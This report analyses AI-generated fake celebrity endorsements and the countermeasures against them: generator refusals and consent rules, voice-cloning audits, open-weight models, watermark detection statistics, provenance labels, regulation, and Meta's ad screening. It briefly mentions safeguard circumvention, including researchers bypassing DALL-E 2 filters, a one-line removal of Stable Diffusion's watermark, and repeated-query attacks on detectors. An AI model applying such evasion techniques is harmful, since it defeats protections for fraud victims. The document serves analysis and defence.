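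Google is more restrictive with video. Its current video model, Gemini Omni Flash, can change what a person says in an existing clip, but Google is withholding this feature while it works out how to offer it safely, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026). This restriction is especially relevant to celebrity fraud because a tool that rewrites speech would make it easier to manipulate genuine clips, as fraudsters did with Andrew Tate. In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google presents avatars as the way for users to put their own voice into a video.

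Sora, OpenAI's video app, had a similar consent rule. In *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI said it took measures to block public figures except those who had registered their own likeness, and they could withdraw permission later. The rule did not protect dead people. After the app's launch on 30 September 2025, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson, and OpenAI cracked down only after protests from families and an actors' union, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the company still saw "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures but let their estates opt out. OpenAI then decided to leave the video business, setting 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the app and 24 September for developer access, according to *OpenAI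 Exits Video Generation*.

### What audits have found

The clearest outside test is of voice cloning. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises an assessment that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published in March 2025. The organisation's researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with each company's product. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice (IT Brew, 2025). Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI also had somewhat better safeguards, but the researchers found weaknesses in both.

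The sign-up checks were no stronger. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address, so a customer could have started cloning voices without proving who they were.

The test used an employee's voice, so it could not show whether any service blocks famous voices. It also did not measure how often companies catch abuse after a voice is cloned. The test is more than a year and a half old, and companies can add a consent check quickly. But it is still good evidence that basic safeguards were optional in this market well after the risk was public.

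The best figures for images come from OpenAI's own tests. The company wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules, ran them through the whole system, and sorted the results using automated labels. The table shows the results for the larger of the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models. The last column gives blocked attempts as a share of all attempts that were either blocked or produced a harmful picture.

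| Type of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown | Share of harmful attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other, including fabricated depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

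The system did worst on wrongdoing, the category closest to fraud, probably because a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary, whereas a sexual image is recognisable from the picture alone. OpenAI does not report separate results for public figures or scams, and a picture of a broadcaster at a desk might have counted as harmless.

These rates do not apply to everyday use because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts. But The Next Web reports OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion images a week, so even one missed fake per million images would mean more than 3,000 a week. OpenAI has since published a system card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6, listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

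Video generators have had less scrutiny. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims circulating online. Sora made videos of 16, according to NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora*. NewsGuard left out claims about named public officials because OpenAI's policy was to refuse them, so the audit did not test the rule that matters most for fake celebrity endorsements. The results do suggest that a service can block famous faces and still produce a convincing fake news report.

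No published audit from 2026 seems to have asked the main video generators for celebrity endorsements and counted the refusals. An auditor could do this at little expense by asking each service to show the same consenting celebrities in a parody, a licensed advertisement and a fake investment offer, then recording which requests it refused. The results would measure both wrongful refusals and missed fakes.

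### Why refusals are hard to aim

Suppose three customers each ask for a 20-second video of Martin Lewis at a desk, talking about savings. One is a comedian, one works for an advertiser that has a contract with him, and one is a fraudster. The generator receives the same words and photograph from all three. To refuse only the fraudster, it needs information that is not in the request. Refusing all three would also stop the comedian and the advertiser.

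Developers already complain that filters block legitimate uses. On Google's developer forum, a user called Xerost described a service that makes short videos of a performer under a signed licence that covers AI-generated content. Google's filter rejected the reference photographs because they showed "certain prominent individuals". The user asked whether Google had any way to review the licence and was told to contact a sales representative. This is one developer's unverified account, but the filter's design explains the problem, because face recognition can identify the person in a photograph but not who has permission to use it. Other users of Google's video tools complain that the filter mistakes invented characters for famous people.

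Google's approved list and OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions offer a way around this. A large advertiser can prove its rights once, and Google or OpenAI can then switch off the filter for that customer. But checking contracts by hand is slow, and the exceptions don't help comedians, who have no contracts with the celebrities they parody.

Wanting to make an advertisement doesn't identify someone as a fraudster either. Resemble AI, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports test, looked for AI-made media in Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. It flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, and judged that 70% of them imitated reality, according to Rijo's *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (2026). The company sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in finding a lot of AI. But even if the true share is half as large, realistic AI footage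 is a normal part of honest advertising.

Much of the fraud also happens outside the generated clip. The promised return may appear only in the caption, and the counterfeit BBC page is behind the link. A clip of a celebrity saying that everyone should look after their savings would break few rules on its own, and the company whose generator made it usually doesn't learn that someone has used it to promote a fake trading platform. A rule against realistic depictions of celebrities without their consent works better here than a rule against scams, because the company can apply it without knowing how the clip will be used.

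### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model privately. Open generators are now good enough to matter for this fraud. *DF26* (2026), another collection for testing detectors, includes clips of people speaking in public, each made by an open-source generator from the first frame of a real video.

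Kamachee and colleagues compare two image generators from 2022 to show the effect of releasing a model for download. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered the training data and the prompts, and suspended suspicious users. Some researchers got past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for download in August 2022, and its safeguards posed no substantial barrier. Within months, communities had formed around making sexual images of particular people, and tools appeared that could learn a person's face from three to five photographs.

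The two models differed in other ways, including their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of downloadable weights. It is still fairly persuasive, because both faced the same demand and abuse grew around the one people could modify.

For video, Kamachee and colleagues found that a few downloadable models dominate the sexual material they examined. The Wan 2.x family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of search hits for adult models on Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, and on an archive of the site. They argue that the developers of these models could considerably reduce the harm by removing sexual material from the training data and adding safeguards before release.

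That remedy works poorly against fraud. A developer can remove pornography from the training data and still have a useful product. A fake celebrity endorsement needs only a person in ordinary clothes talking to a camera, and a video model that could not produce such footage would be of little use. Removing famous people from the data would help a little, but users can supply the celebrity's face themselves.

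Some sellers also offer face-swapping software to fraudsters, and they have no reason to add a consent check. The market for sexual deepfakes suggests how quickly such services can grow. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. A service built on a downloaded model does not need the original developer's approval, so closing one provider's account elsewhere has little effect on it.

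### How Civitai handled requests for real people

A site that hosts downloadable models, such as Civitai, can still set rules about what it will distribute. Civitai had about three million registered users by late 2024. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer measured how well its rules worked in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). They collected 4,847 of the site's bounties, which are public requests offering payment for a model, image or video, from October 2023 to January 2025. They used a language model to find bounties that might involve real people, then had a person check each of those.

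Of all the requests, 323 (about 7%) were confirmed to be for real people. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men, and actors were by far the largest professional group. Only 24 were explicitly sexual. The most active fifth of the users who requested real people posted 56% of the 323 requests.

Civitai's main safeguard was a notice on the page that limited the use of a real person's likeness to non-commercial purposes and safe-for-work images, and told the person how to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-sexual requests but only 58.3% of the sexual ones, and was missing from about 53 pages in all. In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued and some were still on the site when they wrote. Civitai extended its stricter policy to the whole platform in May 2025, after the period their data cover.

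The study measures requests, not what people did with the results, and it includes no evidence of investment fraud. The preference for actresses suggests that most of these users had other aims. Two findings still matter for fraud. First, most bounties of all kinds were for a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches an existing model a new subject or style. Once someone has made one for a particular face, other people can reuse it indefinitely. Second, the average payment for a non-sexual request of any kind was $5.30, far less than the £84 or so spent on advertising space for each fake Starmer advertisement, although some users paid more off the record.

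### Which tools do fraudsters use?

Usually nobody outside the gang knows which program made a fake advertisement. Investigators see a compressed copy and can often tell that it is fake, but rarely what made it. Neither Ramsey's investigation of the Tate videos nor the AI Incident Database's entry on the Swedish fraud identifies the software's developer.

How much refusals can reduce this fraud depends on which tools make the scam videos. If most come from large commercial services, better refusals at a few companies could remove much of the supply, at least until fraudsters switched tools. If most come from downloaded models or criminal software, the same refusals would have little effect. Developers could help to find out by checking advertisements that platforms have removed against their own records of what users generated. A match would identify both the tool and the account.

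### The best case for refusals

Refusals can be worthwhile even if determined users get past them. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm because many people who would abuse an easy tool won't bother with a difficult one. That argument is strongest for casual offenders. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or make a quick fake for fun may give up after a refusal.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how much casual abuse a popular service can enable. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X Corp. and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports the news estimates the commissioner cited, of about 1.8 million such images since 29 December 2025 and more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January. The commissioner did not settle on an exact number. Even if the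 estimates are several times too high, that is a lot of images, and few of the people who made them would have set up a model on their own computers to do so.

Consent checks on voices also protect private citizens, whom a list of protected celebrities would not cover. Consumer Reports notes that scammers have used cloned voices to imitate relatives in distress.

The case for refusals is weaker for organised investment fraud. These fraudsters already pay for advertisements, callers and websites, so they can also pay someone who knows how to use an open model. Refusals would still slow them down with every new version, which would remove some of the advantage they get from AI. Small operators who sell diet pills with a borrowed face may have no technical help and could drop out. But because a few victims can cover a gang's costs, better refusals would probably reduce the number of fakes more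 than the money lost.

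## Do watermarks and AI labels protect the audience?

A company whose generator fails to block a fake endorsement can still mark it with a watermark, provenance metadata or both. The marks help only if someone finds them and acts on them.

### How a watermark works

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, uses two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder detects whether a picture contains such changes. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains them. Google penalises wrong answers from the decoder and limits how far the marked picture may differ from the original. It also crops, compresses and recolours the marked pictures at random during training, so that the networks learn changes that survive ordinary editing. The encoder can also hide a string of bits, called a payload, which can identify, for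 example, the model that made the picture. A longer payload or a tougher mark is harder to keep invisible.

The simplest way to detect a hidden string is to read a string from the file and count the bits that match the company's secret one, as *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes. In an unmarked file, each bit should match with probability one half. For a 64-bit string, chance gives 32 matches on average, with a standard deviation of √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4.

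Suppose the company calls a file marked when at least 48 of the 64 bits match, which is four standard deviations above the average. The probability that an unmarked file passes is the number of 64-bit strings with 48 or more matches, divided by the number of all such strings:

[C(64,48) + C(64,49) + … + C(64,64)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0000387

Here C(64,48) is the number of ways to choose 48 positions out of 64. The result is about one in 25,900, so a platform that checked a billion unmarked files would wrongly flag about 38,700 of them.

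Requiring 56 matches cuts the expected number of false alarms per billion files to about 0.3 but misses more marked files. If compression and cropping leave each bit with an 80% chance of being read correctly, a threshold of 48 catches 87% of marked files and a threshold of 56 catches only 8%. Real systems do better when the edits are mild. With a 48-bit string and a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unedited pictures and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression.

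They also gave each user's copy of the generator a different string, so that they could trace a picture to an account. Among 100,000 users, they identified the right one 98% of the time for unedited pictures and 40% of the time after the combined edit. This may be the more useful application against fraud, because it would help an investigator find the account that produced a removed advertisement.

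The coin-toss assumption needs checking, however. Fernandez and colleagues had to correct their detector because the bits it read from ordinary pictures were biased and correlated. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a theoretical false-alarm rate is often an average over all possible secret keys, but a company picks one key and uses it on everything. In these schemes, the key is the string itself. They tried 1,000 keys for each of three image watermarks, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The average rates across keys stayed below 1%, but on the worst set of pictures, 11.9% of the keys for Stable Signature wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of the pictures.

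Stricter thresholds fix most of this with little loss of detection. When Dao and colleagues lowered the nominal false-positive rate from 1% to 0.0025%, no key's actual rate exceeded 1.5% in their tests, and the detectors still caught at least 99.9% of marked pictures. The tests did not include SynthID's image watermark.

In Google's own test of its SynthID watermark, Gowal and colleagues put 10,000 photographs through 30 kinds of common edit. A version of SynthID that Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of the marked photographs, or 99.72% when each edit was at its harshest. The false-alarm rate was 0.1%, or a million false alarms per billion unmarked files, so a platform would need a stricter setting. The test did not cover deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and tried instead to make the watermark difficult and expensive to remove.

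### Signed records

Provenance metadata is a signed record of how a file was made or edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. When a compatible tool makes or edits a file, it records what it did. The record includes a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. The tool then signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the record since, and can look up whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

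A C2PA provenance record has practically no chance of a false match and can hold far more detail than a watermark. But it is stored separately from the image's pixels, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove the record, and suggests also hiding a watermark in the file that points to a stored copy. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, recommends the same combination.

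A valid signature shows only that a particular signer made certain statements about the file and that nobody has tampered with them, which is less than people tend to assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity, and criticises promotional material that overstates what it does. A fraudster could film an actor reading false promises about bonds and sign the video with an accurate provenance record.

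### From the mark to the viewer

A watermark or label protects someone only if five things go right. The table gives each an illustrative share, not an estimate, to show how they combine.

| What has to happen | Illustrative share | Overall result if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marks its output | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| The mark survives editing and upload | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| The platform looks for it | 0.5 | 3.0% |
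| The platform shows the viewer a label | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| The viewer acts on the label | 0.2 | 7.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015. Of 1,000 people who would otherwise have fallen for an AI-made fake, the marks would protect 15. Doubling any one share doubles the result, but the viewer's response has the most room to improve. If companies perfected the four technical steps and viewers responded no better, the marks would protect only 20% of these people.

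Fraudsters can also choose generators that don't mark their output. If that left only one fake in 20 with a mark, the overall result would fall from 1.5% to 0.15%.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38%. The largest companies have since done more, so the share of AI images with a mark is probably well above the share of tools that add one. OpenAI, for example, started adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, alongside C2PA records, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). But a cautious fraudster can choose a tool without a reliable mark. Fernandez and colleagues noted that anyone running the original downloadable Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by disabling one line of code.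 Their own method builds the mark into the model, which makes it harder to remove, but developers have to choose to use it.

A platform also needs a detector that can read the watermark in a file. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for SynthID. The site recognises files from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and warns that "This is not a general AI detector". If it finds no watermark, that may mean only that the file was made with another tool. Its terms ban bulk checking by software, so an advertising platform could not use it to check every new advertisement, although OpenAI has offered automated checks of its own files since July.

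Google has a reason to limit the number of checks. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker with unrestricted access to a detector can keep altering a file until the detector no longer finds the mark. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six and fooled all but one.

Metadata is easy to lose. An Indicator reporter removed the metadata that many platforms rely on just by saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere. The AI Incident Database records a Washington Post test in which all eight platforms tested stripped the marker from an uploaded AI video. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

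Two Indicator audits give the best measure of how these steps work together. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. In March 2026 it posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

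Some of the failures were incompatibilities. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, notes that Pinterest read the C2PA data in OpenAI's files but not in Google's.

Multiplying the table's three middle shares gives 15%, close to Instagram's 14%. Using LinkedIn's 67% instead would raise the overall result to 6.7%, but Meta's platforms matter more for celebrity investment fraud. The audits used ordinary posts rather than paid advertisements, and Indicator didn't try to hide that its posts were AI-generated, so a fraudster's fakes would probably be labelled less often.

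Platforms have since begun to treat advertisements separately. Meta switched on automatic AI labels for all Facebook and Instagram advertisements on 1 June 2026, and Google added a "How this ad was made" panel on 9 July, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. Advertisers on Meta cannot opt out. Only two of the 3,379 files that Resemble AI flagged in its sample of Facebook and Instagram advertising disclosed the use of AI. Repeating that count would show how well the automatic labels work.

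Viewers can also miss a label that is present. YouTube puts its disclosure in a video's expanded description, and The Verge describes the labels on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as barely visible or easy to miss. Someone scrolling through Facebook, as Karen was, would have little reason to open a panel about how an advertisement was made.

### What viewers do with a label

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its accuracy ratings and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false.

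In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Even after a warning that the video was fake, many still took the confession into account when they judged the person. Knowing that a clip is synthetic evidently doesn't erase its effect on viewers.

Neither experiment involved money, and a news headline differs from an offer to make the reader rich. The Ontario trial measured investment choices, but its browser warnings flagged possible scams, not AI. An AI label on a fake Starmer advertisement would also appear only at the first step of the scam. Karen would have had to trust a small label on Facebook over days of phone calls. It may be optimistic to assume that one viewer in five acts on a label.

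### AI-made is not the same as false

A platform could reject marked advertisements instead of labelling them for viewers. By the table's figures, that would stop 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15% of the AI fakes, ten times as many as a label protects people from. It would also remove honest advertisements made with AI. If Martin Lewis licensed a digital copy of himself to a charity, the charity's advertisement would carry the same mark as a fraudster's.

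AI labels can also appear on real photos that have only been edited. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after photographers complained that it had mislabelled pictures they had merely edited in Photoshop. The new wording is more accurate but gives viewers less information.

An advertisement without an AI label can still be fake. No AI detector would flag the kind of advertisement that Lewis sued Facebook over in 2018. If people learn to expect labels on AI media, an unlabelled fake may look more trustworthy.

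Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal attacks", which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, a fraudster could run a real scam warning from Lewis through an AI editor that adds a mark but changes almost nothing else. Platforms might then label the warning as AI. They propose showing the public only results that a tool can validate with high confidence, along with details of which part of a picture changed.

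### Proving that an endorsement is genuine

The alternative is to mark real endorsements and treat unmarked ones with suspicion. Microsoft's researchers first built the technology behind C2PA for a similar purpose, to show that a news report had reached the reader unaltered. Another standard, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person sign a statement about their relationship to a particular file. A broadcaster who does advertise a pension fund could sign the finished advertisement, and if anyone later changed the video, it would no longer match the signature.

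A missing signature is hard to interpret. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that missing metadata can count as a warning only if nearly all media carry it, which is far from the case. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without its records.

Advertising is much smaller and more controlled than the whole internet, so a platform could require a signature from the person shown, or their agent, before it runs an advertisement in which a famous person recommends an investment. Honest advertisers already need the celebrity's permission, so this would add little work. A celebrity who never endorses anything could tell the platform so. A fraudster would have to forge a signature or steal a signing key, and using a generator that adds no watermark or label would not help.

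Under this scheme, somebody has to check that the person who registers as Günter Mårder is the Swedish investor. News clips and satire in advertisements would need exceptions, which fraudsters would try to exploit. The platform must also detect the famous face, which requires the face matching covered in the next section. But unlike an AI label, the scheme would work equally well against a deepfake, a crude edit and a stolen photograph, and viewers would not have to do anything.

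### The law in December 2026

The European Union's main rules on marking and labelling AI content are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which requires companies that provide generators of audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and it now covers older systems too. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, gave those systems until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

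People who use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes, and the extension did not postpone that duty. It applies to a gang that makes a fake Starmer advertisement, but the gang would ignore it. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg. Such fines may worry a large developer, but not a fraudster whom the police cannot find.

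A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 signatories have committed to providing detection systems, but warns that marking could become a formality if only the companies themselves can test how well their marks work.

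Article 50 covers those who make or use the generators, but not the platforms that show the results. China goes further and has required platforms to review and label AI content since September 2025. India's amended rules for online platforms, effective from 20 February 2026, require labels on synthetic media. Large platforms must also ask users to declare such media and check their declarations.

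California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their generators produce, and to offer a free detection tool. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment will also require large online platforms to check uploaded files for provenance data and let users see it.

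## Can platforms recognise scam advertisements before people see them?

A platform can recognise a scam advertisement without a watermark. Meta receives every Facebook advertisement before users see it, so it has a chance to stop a fake endorsement even if the AI generator didn't refuse to make it.

### From upload to audience

Software does most of the reviewing. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) explains that machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from past examples how to sort new ones, check the text, images and video of every advertisement. Google also considers the landing page, the account's history and the behaviour of the people who manage it, according to a briefing by Keerat Sharma, its head of ads safety, reported in Mir's *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025*. A new website like the one Ramsey examined would look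 suspicious even if the video on it were flawless.

Before each auction, Meta's software estimates the odds that the advertiser is a fraudster, according to the Reuters articles on the website of the Pulitzer Prizes. Meta bans advertisers above a cut-off and lets the rest bid, but charges the suspicious ones more. The winning advertisement then goes to people who seem likely to respond, so someone who clicks on one scam will probably see others. That may be why Karen saw two videos for the same bonds in one day.

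Advertisers can break the rules many times before they lose their accounts. According to a 2024 document that Reuters saw, Meta would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud. Some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes and kept advertising.

Some scams do not violate a platform's policies. In autumn 2024 Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% violated its policies. The following April, staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account posing as Canada's prime minister, and noted that the account would not be flagged under current policies. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had removed the advertisements for other reasons.

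Fraudsters can also show reviewers a harmless page and send customers to a different one, a trick called cloaking. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reports that cloaking had hindered Meta's reviews and that the company has improved its detection of it.

### Matching a famous face

In October 2024 Meta began testing a check for fake celebrity endorsements, which it has since extended. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains that the software turns photographs of a public figure into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the features of a face. When Meta's classifiers flag an advertisement as a possible scam and it contains a famous face, the software compares that face with the public figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the advertisement is a scam,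 it blocks the advertisement. Meta says it deletes the facial data from the advertisement immediately, whether or not the faces match.

Face matching checks only the advertisements that classifiers have already flagged, so if the classifiers flag only 60% of fake endorsements, even perfect matching will miss the other 40%. The signed-endorsement scheme described earlier would require Meta to check every advertisement for registered faces, which is a much larger job and raises harder privacy questions. In Britain and the EU, public figures must opt in even to the present system.

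Meta reported in September 2025 that the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures and that in tests it had more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements Meta caught. That is an improvement, but the share caught could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. Users' reports of such advertisements, as a share of all advertisements shown, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. Meta had introduced other measures too, so face matching may explain only part of the drop.

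Google claims a larger effect from suspending advertisers who impersonate public figures. In 2024 it changed its rules to allow this, and it permanently closed more than 700,000 accounts. Google says reports of these advertisements then fell by 90%. Closing an account hurts a fraudster more than removing one advertisement, because the fraudster needs a new account to advertise again.

Both companies are counting complaints, which is a weak measure of fraud. PPC Land reports that Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee who writes about platforms, made this objection to a similar claim by Meta. If reporting is tedious and nothing happens afterwards, people may stop reporting scams even though the scams continue. Meta's record gives some support to that explanation. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudulent messages.

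Like the generators' face checks, these systems work only for people the company has listed. Asked whether Google could detect imitations of less famous people, Sharma answered, "that's a maybe for now".

Singapore is the best test of what happens when a government demands face matching. Its police disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts impersonating senior politicians in the year to June 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). In September 2025, the police ordered Meta to strengthen facial recognition for those politicians and prioritise reports from Singapore, or face a fine of up to S$1 million.

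Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reported in January 2026 that scams using the listed politicians had decreased after the order, and that fraudsters had switched to people it did not cover. The police responded with a second order covering other office-holders, people at high risk of impersonation and, by 30 June, notable Facebook users in general. The ministry gave no figures for either change, so the total number of scams may have fallen a lot or hardly at all. But the switch is good evidence that the matching worked, because fraudsters would have had little reason to stop using faces that still got through.

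### Documents from inside Meta

Companies' announcements leave out which scam advertisements they decide not to catch. In November and December 2025, Reuters published some of this information about Meta, based on the company's internal documents. The table lists the main findings alongside Stone's replies on behalf of Meta.

| In the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements; the true figure was lower, but Stone would not give it |
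| Meta showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, worth about $7 billion a year | The documents give a selective view; user reports of scam advertisements fell 58% in 18 months, and Meta removed more than 134 million in 2025 up to that point |
| Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud | Reuters printed no specific reply |
| Suspected fraudsters below 95% paid more to advertise, through "penalty bids" | The aim was to make them less competitive; tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue |
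| In the first half of 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

The 15 billion and the 134 million are not comparable, because the first counts every time an advertisement appears on a screen and the second counts advertisements, however often each one appeared. The 10.1% also includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious medical products, so it overstates revenue from fraud even if Meta's estimate was accurate.

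### What 95% certainty implies

Suppose the software puts the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster at *p*. Let C1 be the cost of banning an honest advertiser and C2 the cost of missing a fraudster. On average, a ban costs (1 − *p*) × C1 and leaving the account open costs *p* × C2. The ban is the better choice when

*p* × C2 > (1 − *p*) × C1, which is the same as *p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Meta's rule of banning only when the probability of fraud reaches 0.95 makes sense only if one wrong ban is as bad as 19 missed frauds.

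The 95% threshold is hard to defend for investment fraud. If a scam advertiser that the platform fails to ban defrauds just one person of about £14,900, UK Finance's average loss, a wrong ban would have to cost more than £283,000 to justify the threshold. Few small businesses would lose that much before they could appeal. For a shop that doesn't deliver, the average loss is £671, so a wrong ban would have to cost only about £12,700, which is plausible. A 95% threshold may therefore be reasonable for dubious shops, but a platform could use a much lower one for investment offers.

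The rule can let through many fraudsters whom the software flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 advertisers are fraudsters, and the software flags 90 of them along with nine honest advertisers. Each flagged advertiser is then about 91% likely to be a fraudster. That is below the threshold, so if the software can't distinguish further among the 99, Meta bans none of them.

The calculation assumes that the software's percentages are accurate, which outsiders can't check. It also counts everybody's losses equally. Meta loses a paying customer when it wrongly bans an advertiser, but when it misses a fraud, the victim bears the loss and Meta keeps the advertising fee. A company that considered only its own money would therefore set a high threshold for bans.

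A platform can also hold an advertisement back until its buyer proves their identity, rather than ban it. A hold might cost an honest firm £200 in lost sales. If a fraudulent advertisement would cause a £14,900 loss, a hold would be justified at a probability of fraud as low as 1.3%.

### Penalty bids and the revenue limit

Meta instead made advertisers pay more to win its auctions if its software considered them likely, but not certain, to be fraudsters. In theory this should reduce the number of people who see scams, and Stone's account of the tests suggests that it did. According to the documents, the financial effect was mixed, since Meta sold fewer scam advertisements but earned more from each one.

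Meta has not published the size of the penalty. If it doubled the 2.4 pence per person that the fake Starmer advertisements cost, the money taken from one average investment victim would cover advertising to about 310,000 people instead of 620,000. A gang that found victims more often than that would carry on. The money from one average purchase-scam victim would cover only 14,000 people, down from 28,000. Penalty bids therefore probably drive out frauds that take small sums from each victim first, and do least against the investment scams that take the most money.

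Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argues in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* (2025) that the surcharge is as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky advertisements as to keep fraudsters away, because Meta profits from the penalty. Stone's statement that revenue fell slightly in the tests partly answers this objection, but it doesn't show that Meta would have kept the surcharge if revenue had fallen a lot.

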